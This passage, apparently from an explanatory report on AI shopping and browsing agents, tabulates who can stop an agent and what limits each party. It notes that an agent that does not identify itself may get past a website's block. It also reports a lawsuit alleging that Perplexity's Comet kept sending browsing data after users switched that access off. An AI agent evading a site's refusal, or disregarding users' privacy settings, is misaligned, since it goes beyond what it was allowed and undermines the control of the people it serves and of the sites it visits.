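| Who | How they can stop the agent | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Stop using the agent, or sign out of the website | Nothing the website does, since this is the customer's choice |
| The agent's maker | Remove the website from the agent | The maker may decline, as Meta did |
| The website | Block the agent, or enforce its terms against the customer | It has to recognise the agent |
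| A court | Order the maker to keep the agent out | The website needs a valid legal claim |

The customer can always refuse the agent but can't make a website accept it. An agent that doesn't identify itself may still get past the website's refusal. The August ruling makes that less risky for the agent's maker, but the customer may be breaking terms they agreed to. Search Engine Journal notes that Amazon's Conditions of Use bind the shopper, not Meta, even though Amazon's complaints are about Meta. A customer whose agent is blocked can still place the order by hand.

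The customer's own controls also depend on the software working as described. In a proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026, two Californians allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of every page they visited after they had turned off its access to their browsing history, even when they weren't using the Assistant. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November, and the court has not ruled on the claims.
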